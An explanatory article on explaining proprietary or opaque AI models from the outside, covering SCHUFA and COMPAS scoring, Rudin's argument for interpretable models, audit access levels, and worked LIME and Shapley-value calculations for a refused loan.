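# Explaining Proprietary AI Models from the Outside

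## What is a black-box model, and what is an explanation layer?

A black-box model is one that the person seeking an explanation can observe only through its inputs and outputs, or whose inner workings are too complex to understand. "Model" here means any program that turns an input (a loan application, an X-ray, a typed question) into an output (a score, a label, a paragraph of text). Lenders, courts and hospitals use many such models, often built by other companies. Both these institutions and the people affected may want to know why a model produced a particular output. An explanation layer is software that tries to explain the output from the outside. It sends the model queries or records its outputs, then produces a statement of reasons.

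The term "black box" comes from MIT's wartime Radiation Laboratory, where engineers housed radar components in black-speckled cases, and it spread to any device that people study through its inputs and outputs. In AI, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary, meaning that its vendor keeps it secret. A model can also be both too complicated and proprietary, or neither.

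### Secret models and unreadable models

SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, sells businesses a score that estimates how reliably a consumer will pay. The scoring method it introduced in March 2026 is public and understandable. SCHUFA describes a scale of 100 to 999 points and twelve criteria, each worth a set number of points that consumers can add up themselves. *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*, published by the German technology site mobiflip, lists the criteria, including up to 264 points for a record without payment defaults, up to 94 for twenty years at the same address and 55 for having a mortgage. Suppose a consumer has full marks except that she has no mortgage (minus 55), has not completed an identity check (minus 38), has opened three current accounts or credit cards in the past year (minus 117) and has had four credit enquiries from outside the banking sector (minus 99). Her score is 690, which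 SCHUFA labels "acceptable", and the subtraction explains it without any extra software.

COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, comes close to a simple scorecard that its vendor keeps secret. The vendor, Northpointe, has published the shape of the formula but not the numbers in it. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, reproduce the version for violent crime, which amounts to:

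raw score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

The formula requires only school algebra, but the weights w₁ to w₅ are undisclosed, and so is most of the recipe that turns questionnaire answers into ratings such as "history of violence". Rudin concludes from the documentation that COMPAS would be an interpretable model if it were not a trade secret. In a paper with Wang and Coker, however, she calls it complicated as well as proprietary, since it draws on 137 questionnaire variables. COMPAS is an imperfect example because its short formula depends on a long questionnaire, but it does show how secrecy alone can keep outsiders from understanding a model. When Rudin and colleagues plotted scores from Broward County, Florida, against age, the lowest scores at each age followed a bent curve, whereas the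 documented formula implies a straight line. They could not confirm their reconstruction, because only the designers know the real formula.

With an open-weight neural network the trouble is reversed. Its developer publishes the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training has set, and anyone can download them and run the model. The arithmetic is no mystery either. Each layer multiplies what it receives by a table of weights W, applies a simple nonlinear function σ and passes the result on:

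f(x) = W_L σ(W_{L−1} σ(… σ(W₁x)))

In SCHUFA's table, the 55 points for a mortgage mean the same thing for everybody, but a single weight deep inside a network has no fixed meaning. The quantity it multiplies depends on all the earlier layers and on the rest of the input. Largely for this reason, Rudin counts deep learning models as the unreadable kind of black box. She notes that openness still helps, because outsiders at least know which variables such a model uses and what form it has.

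ChatGPT is secret because OpenAI does not release its weights, and unreadable because it is a very large neural network. Rudin points out that a secret model with few terms is easy to reverse-engineer, so a vendor that wants to protect its secret has an incentive to make the model complicated even when a simpler one would do. Publishing a neural network's weights would end the secrecy but would not make the model readable, so a bank that had every weight would still not know what explanation to write to a customer.

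### A refused loan

A lender might, for example, buy credit scores from a vendor. The lender sends an applicant's data to the vendor's API (application programming interface, a channel through which one program sends requests to another) and gets back a number, say 583. The lender's own rule is to refuse anyone below 600, so it refuses this applicant and must write to tell her why. The vendor's model is a large neural network that the vendor keeps secret, so it is a black box to the lender in both senses.

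Even with an open scorecard on the market, an applicant may know her exact score while the lender bases its decision on something else. SCHUFA's *are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* reports that around 25 percent of companies had switched from its older industry scores to the new one in the summer of 2026, with a transition period that runs to the end of 2028. SCHUFA also sells a separate mortgage score, according to *Bericht: Schufa nutzt weitere Scores neben neuem Hauptscore*, a news item on research by the Süddeutsche Zeitung and the broadcaster NDR. Lenders receive it about 300 times a week, compared with some 300,000 times for the new main score, and consumers do not see it in SCHUFA's app. SCHUFA has promised to show it there, with all its criteria, once it matters to consumers in the mortgage market. Businesses can also buy additional credit data on request,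 and Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) reports criticism that this practice lacks transparency.

Whatever the lender writes about the applicant's score of 583 will be a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of a model's output produced after the model is built, without changing the model. The software that generates this account is the explanation layer, and the vendor, the lender or a third party can run it. For instance, the lender's layer might send altered copies of the applicant's file to the API and record how the score changes.

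A local explanation concerns one output, such as this applicant's 583. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over all inputs, such as what tends to raise or lower the vendor's scores. The two can differ a good deal. Past defaults may matter most across the whole population, while this applicant has never defaulted and lost points for other reasons.

Feature attribution gives each part of the input, or feature, a score for how much it contributed to the output. In an invented example where the average score is 650, the applicant's five recent loan applications might contribute −48, her credit history of only two years −31, and her nine years at the same address +12. These sum to −67, the difference between the average and her score of 583. A counterfactual explanation describes a similar input that would have received a different output. For example, with two fewer loan applications,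 she would have scored 604 and passed. A surrogate is a simple model fitted to imitate the black box, either near one input or overall. Rudin mostly uses "explanation" to mean a surrogate, and she considers the word misleading.

Her complaint turns on fidelity, which is how closely an explanation or surrogate matches what the explained model does. The simplest measure is the share of n test inputs on which the surrogate g gives the same answer as the model f:

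fidelity = (number of inputs xᵢ with g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)) / n

Rudin observes that a surrogate that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong 10 percent of the time. If the lender based a thousand refusal letters on it, and its errors were spread evenly, about a hundred applicants would get a letter citing a rule under which they would not have been refused.

A surrogate can also match a model's outputs but calculate them differently. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Both factors are correlated with race in the data Rudin has worked with, so a surrogate that uses race could predict such a model's outputs fairly well and score high on the formula above. Anyone who took the surrogate for an explanation would wrongly conclude that the model uses race.

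### Levels of access

An explanation layer's capabilities depend on what its operator can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box, grey-box, white-box and outside-the-box access, and the levels in the table follow that division.

| Level of access | What the holder can do | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only (query access) | Choose inputs and read the outputs | Customers of a closed model; most outside auditors |
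| Outputs with probabilities (one form of grey-box access) | Also read how probable the model rates each possible output | The vendor; customers whose API returns these figures |
| Weights (white-box access) | Read and run the weights and internal activations, and retrain the model | The vendor; anyone, if the model is open-weight |
| Training data and documentation (outside-the-box access) | Examine the data, code, methods and internal test results | The vendor; others in extracts, or where a law gives them a right to more |

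Models that return probabilities usually return them as log-probabilities. For a language model, a log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a token, which is a word or piece of a word. Probabilities are useful for simpler models too. If a credit model returns only the label "high risk", an applicant with a 51 percent probability of being high risk looks the same as one with a 99 percent probability. Their log-probabilities differ, at about −0.67 and −0.01.

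The access levels in the table's first three rows are nested. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, explain that anyone who holds the weights can compute the log-probabilities, and that log-probabilities carry more information than outputs alone. Training data and documentation are separate kinds of access, not a higher level. The same data can produce many different models, depending on design choices and the starting values of the weights, so the data alone cannot determine how the finished model treats an applicant. The weights, meanwhile, do not record what the developers were trying to achieve. Cen and Alur cite Facebook's News Feed, whose training objective around 2017 counted an emoji reaction five times as heavily as a "like". The change amplified emotional content, but Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from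 a whistleblower in 2021.

Outsiders mostly have the lowest level of access. Casper and colleagues found that, as far as was publicly known, voluntary outside audits of closed systems up to January 2024 had relied on queries and limited documentation, such as model cards (short published descriptions of a model). Regulators can have more access. Cen and Alur note that the European Union's data protection authorities have broad powers to test for compliance, though the same body of law requires those measures to be necessary and proportionate.

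The refused applicant has none of these levels of access, because she sees only the output for her own file and cannot resubmit it with a different income to see what happens.

### Four parties, four questions

Everyone involved in the refusal can ask "why?", and a good answer for one of them may be useless to another.

The vendor's engineers, who can open the model, want to know why the program produced 583 from this file, often so they can find a fault. The fault may be in the data rather than the model. Rudin estimates that if people mistype 1 percent of the 130-odd entries in COMPAS, more than half of all questionnaires contain at least one error (about 73 percent if errors are independent, from 1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A perfectly faithful explanation of a score based on a mistyped entry would describe the effect of that entry as typed.

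The lender needs to explain the refusal, which depends only partly on the score. The lender also chose the threshold of 600 and may have its own rules about income. According to *Bericht*, SCHUFA told the journalists that banks follow their internal guidelines when deciding whether to offer a contract, and that it cannot say how they use the additional information they buy. An explanation layer that queries only the vendor's API will miss how the lender makes its decision. It can explain the score of 583 in detail and still omit that the lender would have accepted the same score a month earlier, when the threshold was lower.

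The applicant wants to know why this happened to her, whether it is correct and what she could do about it. She often compares the result with her own past. vzbv (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations, collected complaints about the new SCHUFA score from people whose rating had dropped although neither their finances nor their payment behaviour had changed. One consumer, now rated only "good", called the downgrade neither transparent nor justified. Even a complete table of points does not answer that complaint if the formula changed rather than the applicant's file. Advice on what to do next can also fall short, because two counterfactuals may both be true. For example, she might have qualified with $5,000 less debt and 50% more savings, or with a job that paid $500 more a week. Which of them helps depends on how difficult each change would be for her, and Rudin notes that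 this information is very hard to obtain.

A regulator usually wants to know whether the system puts some group of applicants at an unlawful disadvantage. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires a yearly bias audit of automated employment tools. Cen and Alur list what the auditor must calculate, including selection rates and impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. An explanation of a single rejection could not supply those figures. A regulator may also ask why the vendor designed the model as it did, because much of US law takes intent into account, and answering that requires documents as well as queries. A further legal question is how much of the vendor's calculation the applicant herself may demand to see. In October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice took up a case about how far SCHUFA had to explain its scoring method to the people it scored, as reported in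 ntv's *Wie entsteht mein Schufa-Score?* (2026).

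## Why do explanation layers matter mainly for black-box models?

People don't need extra software to explain a consumer's score from SCHUFA's table of points, or the output of any other model whose calculation they can follow from input to output. Rudin's example is a scorecard that estimates how likely a released prisoner is to be arrested within three years. The RiskSLIM algorithm chose the items and points from data. The card gives one point for two or more prior arrests, another for a longer record, one for a prior arrest under a local ordinance and one for being 18 to 24 at release. It subtracts a point for being 40 or older.

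| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2, for a risk of 73.1 percent. One point comes from his arrests and one from his age. At 30 he would have scored 1, for a risk of 50 percent. The card therefore gives both a feature attribution and a counterfactual, and both have perfect fidelity because the explanation and the model are the same thing.

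Running an attribution tool on such a card would mostly return what is printed on it. Two widely used methods are SHAP, which averages the effect of fixing a feature at the person's own value, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs near one input. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, cite proofs that both methods recover the coefficients of a linear model. For SHAP, the reason takes only a few lines. A linear model has the form

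f(x) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b_d x_d

One common version of SHAP fills in unknown features from the population at large. Replacing the population average m_j of feature j with this person's value x_j changes the output by b_j(x_j − m_j), whatever the other features are. This version of SHAP averages that change over all combinations of the other features, so the feature's contribution is also b_j(x_j − m_j). The card provides everything needed to calculate this except the population average. If a fifth of released prisoners were aged 18 to 24 (an invented figure), the young man's age would contribute 1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8 points.

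Günther and colleagues point out that such guarantees cover simple functions, but people most need explanations of complex ones. According to their theorem, common methods are uninformative about complex functions unless something more is known.

### Too long to read, or open but unreadable

A linear model can also be too long to read. A spam filter, for example, might have a weight for each of 20,000 words. Rudin cites an estimate from psychology that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two, so software that shows the ten largest contributions to an email's score is useful. This software is an explanation layer, but an exact one, because the other 19,990 contributions add up to a known remainder and the reader can see how much the short list leaves out.

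Rudin also shows that the reason for a single decision can be short even when the model is long. Her example is a credit model that refuses a loan if any one of possibly hundreds of conditions holds, such as "at least four bad past trades" (credit accounts that went wrong) or "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades". A refused applicant needs to see only one condition that she met, because that condition alone is enough for refusal. Approvals are harder to explain because they require that none of the conditions holds, but Rudin assumes that the lender does not have to justify approvals.

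Even people who have an open-weight neural network's weights can't read how it works, so a doctor who wants to know why it gave an X-ray a particular label still needs an explanation layer. Full access to the network does not guarantee a good explanation. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that influence a network's output. Rudin shows two for a photograph of a Siberian husky, one with the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one with the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. The maps show which part of the picture the network uses but not how it uses it.

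People need an explanation layer mainly when a model is too hard to understand even with full access to it. Secrecy also creates a need for one, because it can force outsiders to guess at a formula they could otherwise read.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin thinks that explanation layers are the wrong remedy for high-stakes decisions such as bail, parole and medical diagnosis. She begins by arguing that if a surrogate model agreed with the black box on every possible input, it would be the same function and could replace the black box. A surrogate that is simpler than the black box must therefore give a different answer on at least one input.

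This argument holds for surrogate models but not for every kind of explanation. A statement such as "With two fewer loan applications, you would have scored 604" can be exactly true of a neural network without reproducing the network. In Rudin's own credit model, one short condition can fully account for a refusal.

Rudin's next premise is that users cannot tell which explanations are wrong. If a tenth are wrong, a judge who cannot identify them has reason to distrust them all, and Rudin concludes that the judge cannot trust the black box either. That last step seems too strong. Without explanations, a hospital can still measure a model's accuracy on past patients, though it cannot check the model's reasoning about a current patient.

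*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, observes that the field developed around low-stakes tasks such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, whereas in a high-stakes decision even one false positive or false negative could be too many. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google used an air-quality model from BreezoMeter. According to Rudin, it rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while several other models rated it dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. Because the model is proprietary, outsiders cannot find out what went wrong.

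These premises would do little to support Rudin's conclusion if black boxes were far more accurate, because a patient might reasonably accept a poor explanation in exchange for a better chance of a correct diagnosis. Her conclusion therefore depends on her claim that there is no general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. She makes this claim more firmly for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages and arrests, than for the raw pixels of a photograph.

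Part of Rudin's evidence comes from her own projects. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by fixing mistakes in the data, which they found partly because they could read the models. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box to predict loan defaults and then explain it. She reports no difference in performance between the interpretable and the black-box entries, and an interpretable model she co-developed won one of the prizes.

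She also offers a reason why accurate, readable models might be common. For a given dataset, take all the models whose error is close to the best achievable:

Rashomon set = { f : error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε }

Here ε is a small tolerance. Finite data often leave many models in this set, and Rudin suspects that a large and varied set will usually contain a simple model. This is a conjecture about typical data, so it doesn't guarantee that a simple model exists for a particular hospital's problem, or show how to find one.

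She therefore concludes that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. She suggests a rule against deploying a black box where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. She accepts that some high-stakes task might need a black box, but says she has not come across one.

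### COMPAS and a three-rule list

The best-known evidence concerns COMPAS, the secret score for defendants. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), another paper that Rudin co-wrote, uses the records of 6,907 people in Broward County who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 and 2014. Its algorithm, CORELS, searches for the list of if-then rules that minimises

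share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ set at 0.005, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least half a percentage point to earn its place. The typical result predicts a new charge within two years for:

1. men aged 18 to 20;
2. otherwise, people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences;
3. otherwise, anyone with more than three prior offences.

The list predicts no new charge for everyone else. The researchers split the data into ten parts and tested each list on the part left out of its training. On average, the lists were right 66.5 percent of the time and COMPAS 66.0 percent, counting a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of reoffending. The half-point difference is negligible because the results varied by almost two percentage points from one part to another.

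Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, independently reached a similar result. They found that a linear predictor with just two features was nearly equivalent to COMPAS, and that people with little or no criminal justice expertise predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS did. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the human experiment and added a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that is fairly easy to interpret.

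| Predictor | Information used | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 137 questionnaire variables | 66.0% | *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* |
| CORELS rule lists | Age, sex, prior offences | 66.5% | *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* |
| COMPAS | 137 questionnaire variables | 65% | Lin and colleagues |
| Logistic regression | Five risk factors | 68% | Lin and colleagues |
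| Untrained people, told after each guess whether they were right | The same five risk factors | 64% | Lin and colleagues |

None of these figures is impressive. About 46 percent of the people in the CORELS data reoffended, so predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right about 54 percent of the time.

More information can also help in ways that simple accuracy does not capture. Using data from a different risk assessment, Lin and colleagues added ten factors, including employment and substance use, to their logistic regression. Its yes-or-no accuracy barely changed, but it became better at ranking people from lowest to highest risk. This suggests that two features are not always enough, but interpretable models can use more, since a logistic regression with fifteen factors is still readable.

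COMPAS is a weak test of the supposed trade-off. Experts designed it by hand, so simple rules that match it show that courts can do without a secret questionnaire, but not that such rules can match a neural network. Rudin and colleagues support the latter claim with other studies, on several datasets, in which interpretable models predicted reoffending as accurately as black-box machine learning.

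The dispute over race and COMPAS shows what can happen when outsiders have to explain a secret model. *Algorithmic fairness* recounts that in 2016 ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been misclassified as higher risk. ProPublica also fitted its own formula to the scores and concluded that being Black raised a defendant's score even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin and colleagues reply that ProPublica assumed a linear effect of age. After subtracting their estimate of age's nonlinear effect, they found that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race.

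The CORELS lists have similar racial differences in their error rates, but anyone can see that race is not among their inputs. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* suggests that the differences arise because Black defendants in the data were younger and had longer records, with an average of 4.4 crimes compared with 2.6 for white defendants. People can still disagree about whether such a list is fair, but both sides would be judging the same rules.

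Even a three-rule list can need explanation. A 19-year-old man with five prior offences matches the first rule, which mentions his age and sex. But a woman of the same age and record would get the same prediction from the third rule, so his sex made no difference. Such cases give some support to *No silver bullet*, which argues that interpretable models need explanations too and notes that no rigorous definition of "interpretable" exists. Unlike with a black-box model, though, anyone who has the list can work out the explanation exactly.

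### When a readable model is not available

Rudin's case is weakest for images and language. She acknowledges that the choice of algorithm makes a large difference for raw data such as pixels and sound. For images, she describes a partial solution, a neural network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of its training images. It might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because the head and throat resemble stored examples, and the weighted similarities determine its answer. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks her colleagues built them from, but they still contain a learned measure of similarity that is harder to read than a scorecard. For open-ended writing and conversation, no readable model performs nearly as well as a large language model.

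*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* says that medicine and biology also have problems that resist simple models. It cites Watson and colleagues' argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. Rudin could accept this principle and still ask whether anyone had seriously tried to build an interpretable alternative.

Other organisations use a black box because they bought one. The lender in the earlier example gets its scores through an API and cannot rewrite the vendor's model. It could switch vendors or build its own scorecard, but Rudin concedes that interpretable models take effort and expertise, and that many organisations have no analysts trained to make them. Vendors also have little reason to offer one, because a court can copy a three-rule list for free, while the US government pays to use COMPAS. Rudin therefore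 looks to regulation to change the market. Until that happens, organisations that rely on proprietary models must often choose between an imperfect explanation and none, even though the lender still has to write to the applicant and a public authority still has to justify its decisions.

### Explanations as idealised models

One reply from the philosophy of science is that surrogates can be useful even though they are inaccurate and calculate their outputs differently from the black box. Scientists learn a great deal from models they know are false. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules did not attract one another. They do, but the law works well under many conditions, and leaving out the attraction makes it simple enough to use. Its success also shows that the attraction hardly matters under those conditions.

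On this view, a LIME explanation of a credit score is an idealisation of the same kind. It replaces a neural network with a short linear formula, ignores minor features and considers only files similar to the applicant's. The applicant gets an idea of which small changes would affect her score, but not an accurate picture of the whole network. Rudin herself grants that explanations can expose errors. She describes a network that classified chest X-rays partly by the word "portable", which appeared on images from a particular type of machine, and says that even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed the problem.

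The comparison with the ideal gas law rebuts the claim that an unfaithful explanation can never provide understanding, but it does not show that any particular explanation succeeds. Physicists know where the ideal gas law breaks down because they have measured real gases, whereas a lender may not know how far from the applicant's file its linear formula holds. The lender can partly find out by sending altered files to the API and comparing the scores with the formula's predictions. The idealisation defence includes a call for such testing and a concession that LIME and SHAP often identify different features as most important. A refusal letter has to meet a stricter standard, because a formula that is roughly right for similar applicants can give the wrong reason for the one being refused.

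## How does a tool explain a model that it can only query?

An API that scores real loan applicants will also score invented ones, so a tool with only query access can check how the model would score a refused applicant who earned more or owed less. All the methods below work this way, but they differ in which inputs they send and how they summarize the outputs for people.

The arithmetic is easier to follow with a simpler score than the one in the earlier example. Suppose the score depends only on income and debt, runs from 0 to 1 and estimates the probability that the applicant will repay. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.50. The refused applicant earns $30,000 a year and owes $20,000, and the lender compares her with a typical applicant, who earns $50,000 and owes $10,000. Mixing their incomes and debts gives four files to send to the API:

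| Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 (typical) | $10,000 (typical) | 0.60 |
| $30,000 (hers) | $10,000 (typical) | 0.50 |
| $50,000 (typical) | $20,000 (hers) | 0.45 |
| $30,000 (hers) | $20,000 (hers) | 0.30 |

Her score is 0.30 below the typical applicant's. A feature attribution divides that gap between her income and her debt.

### LIME: a straight line near one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME to find out which parts of an input raise or lower a model's output for similar inputs. The method has four steps:

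1. The tool divides the input into parts that people can recognise, such as the words of an email or the entries in a loan file.
2. It makes N altered copies, each with a random selection of parts switched off, and queries the model for every copy. Switching off a word means deleting it, and switching off a patch of an image means greying it out.
3. It gives each copy z a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original x: π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).
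4. It fits a linear formula g with at most K parts, choosing the coefficients that make the weighted error Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² as small as possible.

The coefficients of g are the explanation. With N set to 5,000, a laptop took under three seconds to explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 decision trees. Explaining one prediction by Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes. Querying someone else's API may be slower than running a model locally. At ten queries a second, the 5,000 queries needed to explain one applicant's result would take more than eight minutes.

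In one of the paper's examples, LIME revealed a flaw that was not apparent from a classifier's accuracy. The classifier sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and it was right on 94 percent of the posts held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class.

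The user has to choose σ, the width of the neighbourhood, and the choice affects the answer. In the loan example, let "switched off" mean "set to the typical applicant's value", and suppose the tool queries each of the four files once. If σ is very large, all four files count about equally, and the best-fitting line has a coefficient of −0.125 for income and −0.175 for debt. If σ is very small, the line depends almost entirely on her own file and the two that differ from it in one entry, and the coefficients are −0.15 for income and −0.20 for debt. With σ = 1, they are about −0.137 and −0.187, and the four scores provide no basis for choosing one width over another.

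The differences are small here because the example is nearly linear. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) show how large such differences can get, using a wavy curve with a single input variable. They fit straight lines around the same point over ranges of different widths. Some lines rise and others fall, so some imply that increasing the input raises the score and others that it lowers it. The line that most closely matches the curve at the starting point predicts that an input of −2.5 would bring the score down to −10, but the true score there is 91.5.

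LIME is also limited by the features it uses and by its linear model. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No list of important patches can explain that label, because the tone belongs to the whole picture. A straight line may fit badly even close to the input, so they suggest showing users an estimate of the fit. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that fitting the line introduces further uncertainty. The altered copies are a random sample, so a second run for the same applicant can give somewhat different coefficients.

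### Shapley values: dividing the gap

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. In an explanation, the features are the players and the model's score is the payoff. *RKHS-SHAP* (2021) credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko as among the first to apply Shapley values to a model's predictions. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) then showed that LIME and several other methods all explain a prediction as a sum of contributions from its features, and proposed SHAP as the common standard.

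The difficulty in dividing the gap is that a feature's effect can depend on what else has already changed. Start with the typical applicant and switch to the refused applicant's income first. The score falls from 0.60 to 0.50, so income accounts for −0.10, and switching to her debt then accounts for −0.20. In the opposite order, debt comes first and accounts for −0.15, which leaves −0.15 for income. The Shapley value is the average over the possible orders:

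income = ½ × (−0.10 − 0.15) = −0.125

debt = ½ × (−0.20 − 0.15) = −0.175

The two contributions add up to −0.30, the whole gap. For M features, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the score when the features in the set S have the applicant's values and the rest have background values. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

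Lundberg and Lee show that these are the only contributions with three properties. The contributions add up to the difference between the starting score and the actual score. A missing feature contributes nothing. If the vendor changes the model so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, that feature's contribution does not fall. LIME's usual weights do not guarantee the first or the third property. With a very small σ, for example, LIME's contributions for the applicant summed to −0.35, although the difference was −0.30.

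Even with these properties, the two numbers leave something out. The applicant's low income costs 0.10 when her debt is typical but 0.15 when her debt is high. The extra cost of having both is the interaction:

0.30 − 0.50 − 0.45 + 0.60 = −0.05

Shapley's formula splits the interaction effect of −0.05 equally between income and debt. Income's contribution of −0.125 is its separate effect of −0.10 plus −0.025, and debt's contribution of −0.175 is its separate effect of −0.15 plus −0.025. A reader who sees only the final contributions cannot tell that there was an interaction.

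That can matter to the applicant. A second vendor's model might have no interaction and score the middle two files at 0.475 and 0.425, with the other two unchanged. Its Shapley values would also be −0.125 and −0.175. If the applicant reduced her debt to $10,000, the first model would score her at 0.50 and the lender would approve her, but the second would score her at 0.475 and the lender would refuse her again. This difference appears in the table of four scores but not in the attributions.

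Printing such a table is not practical for a longer file, and neither is the exact calculation. Two features need four combinations, ten need 1,024 and thirty need more than a billion. Lundberg and Lee's solution, Kernel SHAP, uses the same kind of regression as LIME but with different weights. For a combination in which k of the M features have the applicant's values, the weight is

π = (M − 1) / [ (M choose k) × k × (M − k) ]

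The weight is infinite for k = 0 and k = M, which forces the line to match the starting score and the actual score exactly. In the loan example, the line must give 0.60 for the typical applicant and 0.30 for the refused one, so it cannot also match 0.50 and 0.45. The best fit misses each by 0.025 and again yields −0.125 and −0.175. The interaction now appears as an error in the fit, which a tool could report.

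With ten features, a combination that includes one of the applicant's values has seventy times the weight of one that includes five. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) explains that most combinations therefore matter little, and that Kernel SHAP samples them in proportion to their weights instead of trying them all. An alternative is to average over a random sample of feature orders. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared the two approaches and found the regression much more accurate for non-linear models, including a decision tree that used only 3 of 100 features.

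### The choice of background

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) describes Kernel SHAP as one case of a general method, in which the user chooses a type of simple model, a way of altering the input and a measure of error, and then finds the best fit. Kernel SHAP alters the input by replacing the applicant's values with values from other people's files. SHAP users call these files the background data, and whoever runs the tool chooses them.

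The table below repeats the Shapley calculation for the same applicant, model and score of 0.30, changing only the comparison. For the second row, suppose that the API also returns 0.80 for a recently approved applicant with an income of $70,000 and a debt of $5,000, 0.55 when that applicant's income is replaced with the refused applicant's, and 0.60 when the debt is replaced instead.

| Compared with | Starting score | Income | Debt |
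|---|---|---|---|
| Typical applicant ($50,000, $10,000) | 0.60 | −0.125 | −0.175 |
| Approved applicant ($70,000, $5,000) | 0.80 | −0.275 | −0.225 |
| Someone with her income and typical debt | 0.50 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Someone with typical income and her debt | 0.45 | −0.15 | 0 |

Her main problem is debt in the first row and income in the second. In each of the last two rows, one feature contributes nothing because the other person has the same value. All four rows are correct, but they explain different gaps. The second suits an applicant who wants to know why the lender approved somebody else, while the third might suit one who cannot change her income and wants to know what else held her back. If a letter lists the contributions without naming the comparison, the reader has to guess which gap they explain.

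Tools often use many background files. If they simply substitute values from those files, the result is the average of the results for each file. A background made up of the typical applicant and the approved applicant would give −0.20 for both income and debt, a tie that appears in neither row. Using more files also takes more queries. With 100 background files and ten features, exact Shapley values take about 100,000.

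A lender that buys scores also lacks the vendor's training data. It can use its own past applicants as the background, but they may be richer or poorer than the population the vendor used. The contributions it calculates could then differ from the vendor's, even though both ran the same software on the same model.

### Removing a feature

A credit model usually needs a value in every field, so a tool cannot remove a feature without putting something in its place. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the average score among people who share the known values. If only the applicant's income is known, the tool averages over the debts of people with that income. Since this average is hard to estimate, they also allow a shortcut that treats features as independent and averages over everybody's debts. A further shortcut fills in the average debt and makes a single query, which gives the same result only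 if the model is linear in the missing features. Günther and colleagues call the original definition "observational" and the version with independent features "interventional".

The two versions can differ on whether a feature matters. Suppose a model ignores income and returns 0.80 for low debt and 0.40 for high debt. Half of all applicants have low income and high debt, and the other half have high income and low debt, so the average score is 0.60. An applicant with low income and high debt scores 0.40. In the interventional version, fixing her income doesn't change the expected score, so income gets 0 and debt gets −0.20. In the observational version, knowing that her income is low also reveals that her debt is high. Either feature alone therefore lowers the expected score to 0.40, and each gets −0.10.

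The lender should not write that low income reduced this applicant's score, since the model never used income. That seems to favour the interventional version, but that version has to query the model about people with low income and low debt, who don't exist in this population. The same problem occurs whenever features are correlated. Combining a 22-year-old's age with a background applicant's credit history can produce a 22-year-old who has been borrowing for 25 years. The training data included no such people, so the model's score for them may be close to arbitrary, but the tool still includes it in the average. The observational version avoids these impossible combinations, but it needs enough data to estimate what real people with each combination of values look like, and it can attribute part of a score to features that the model ignores.

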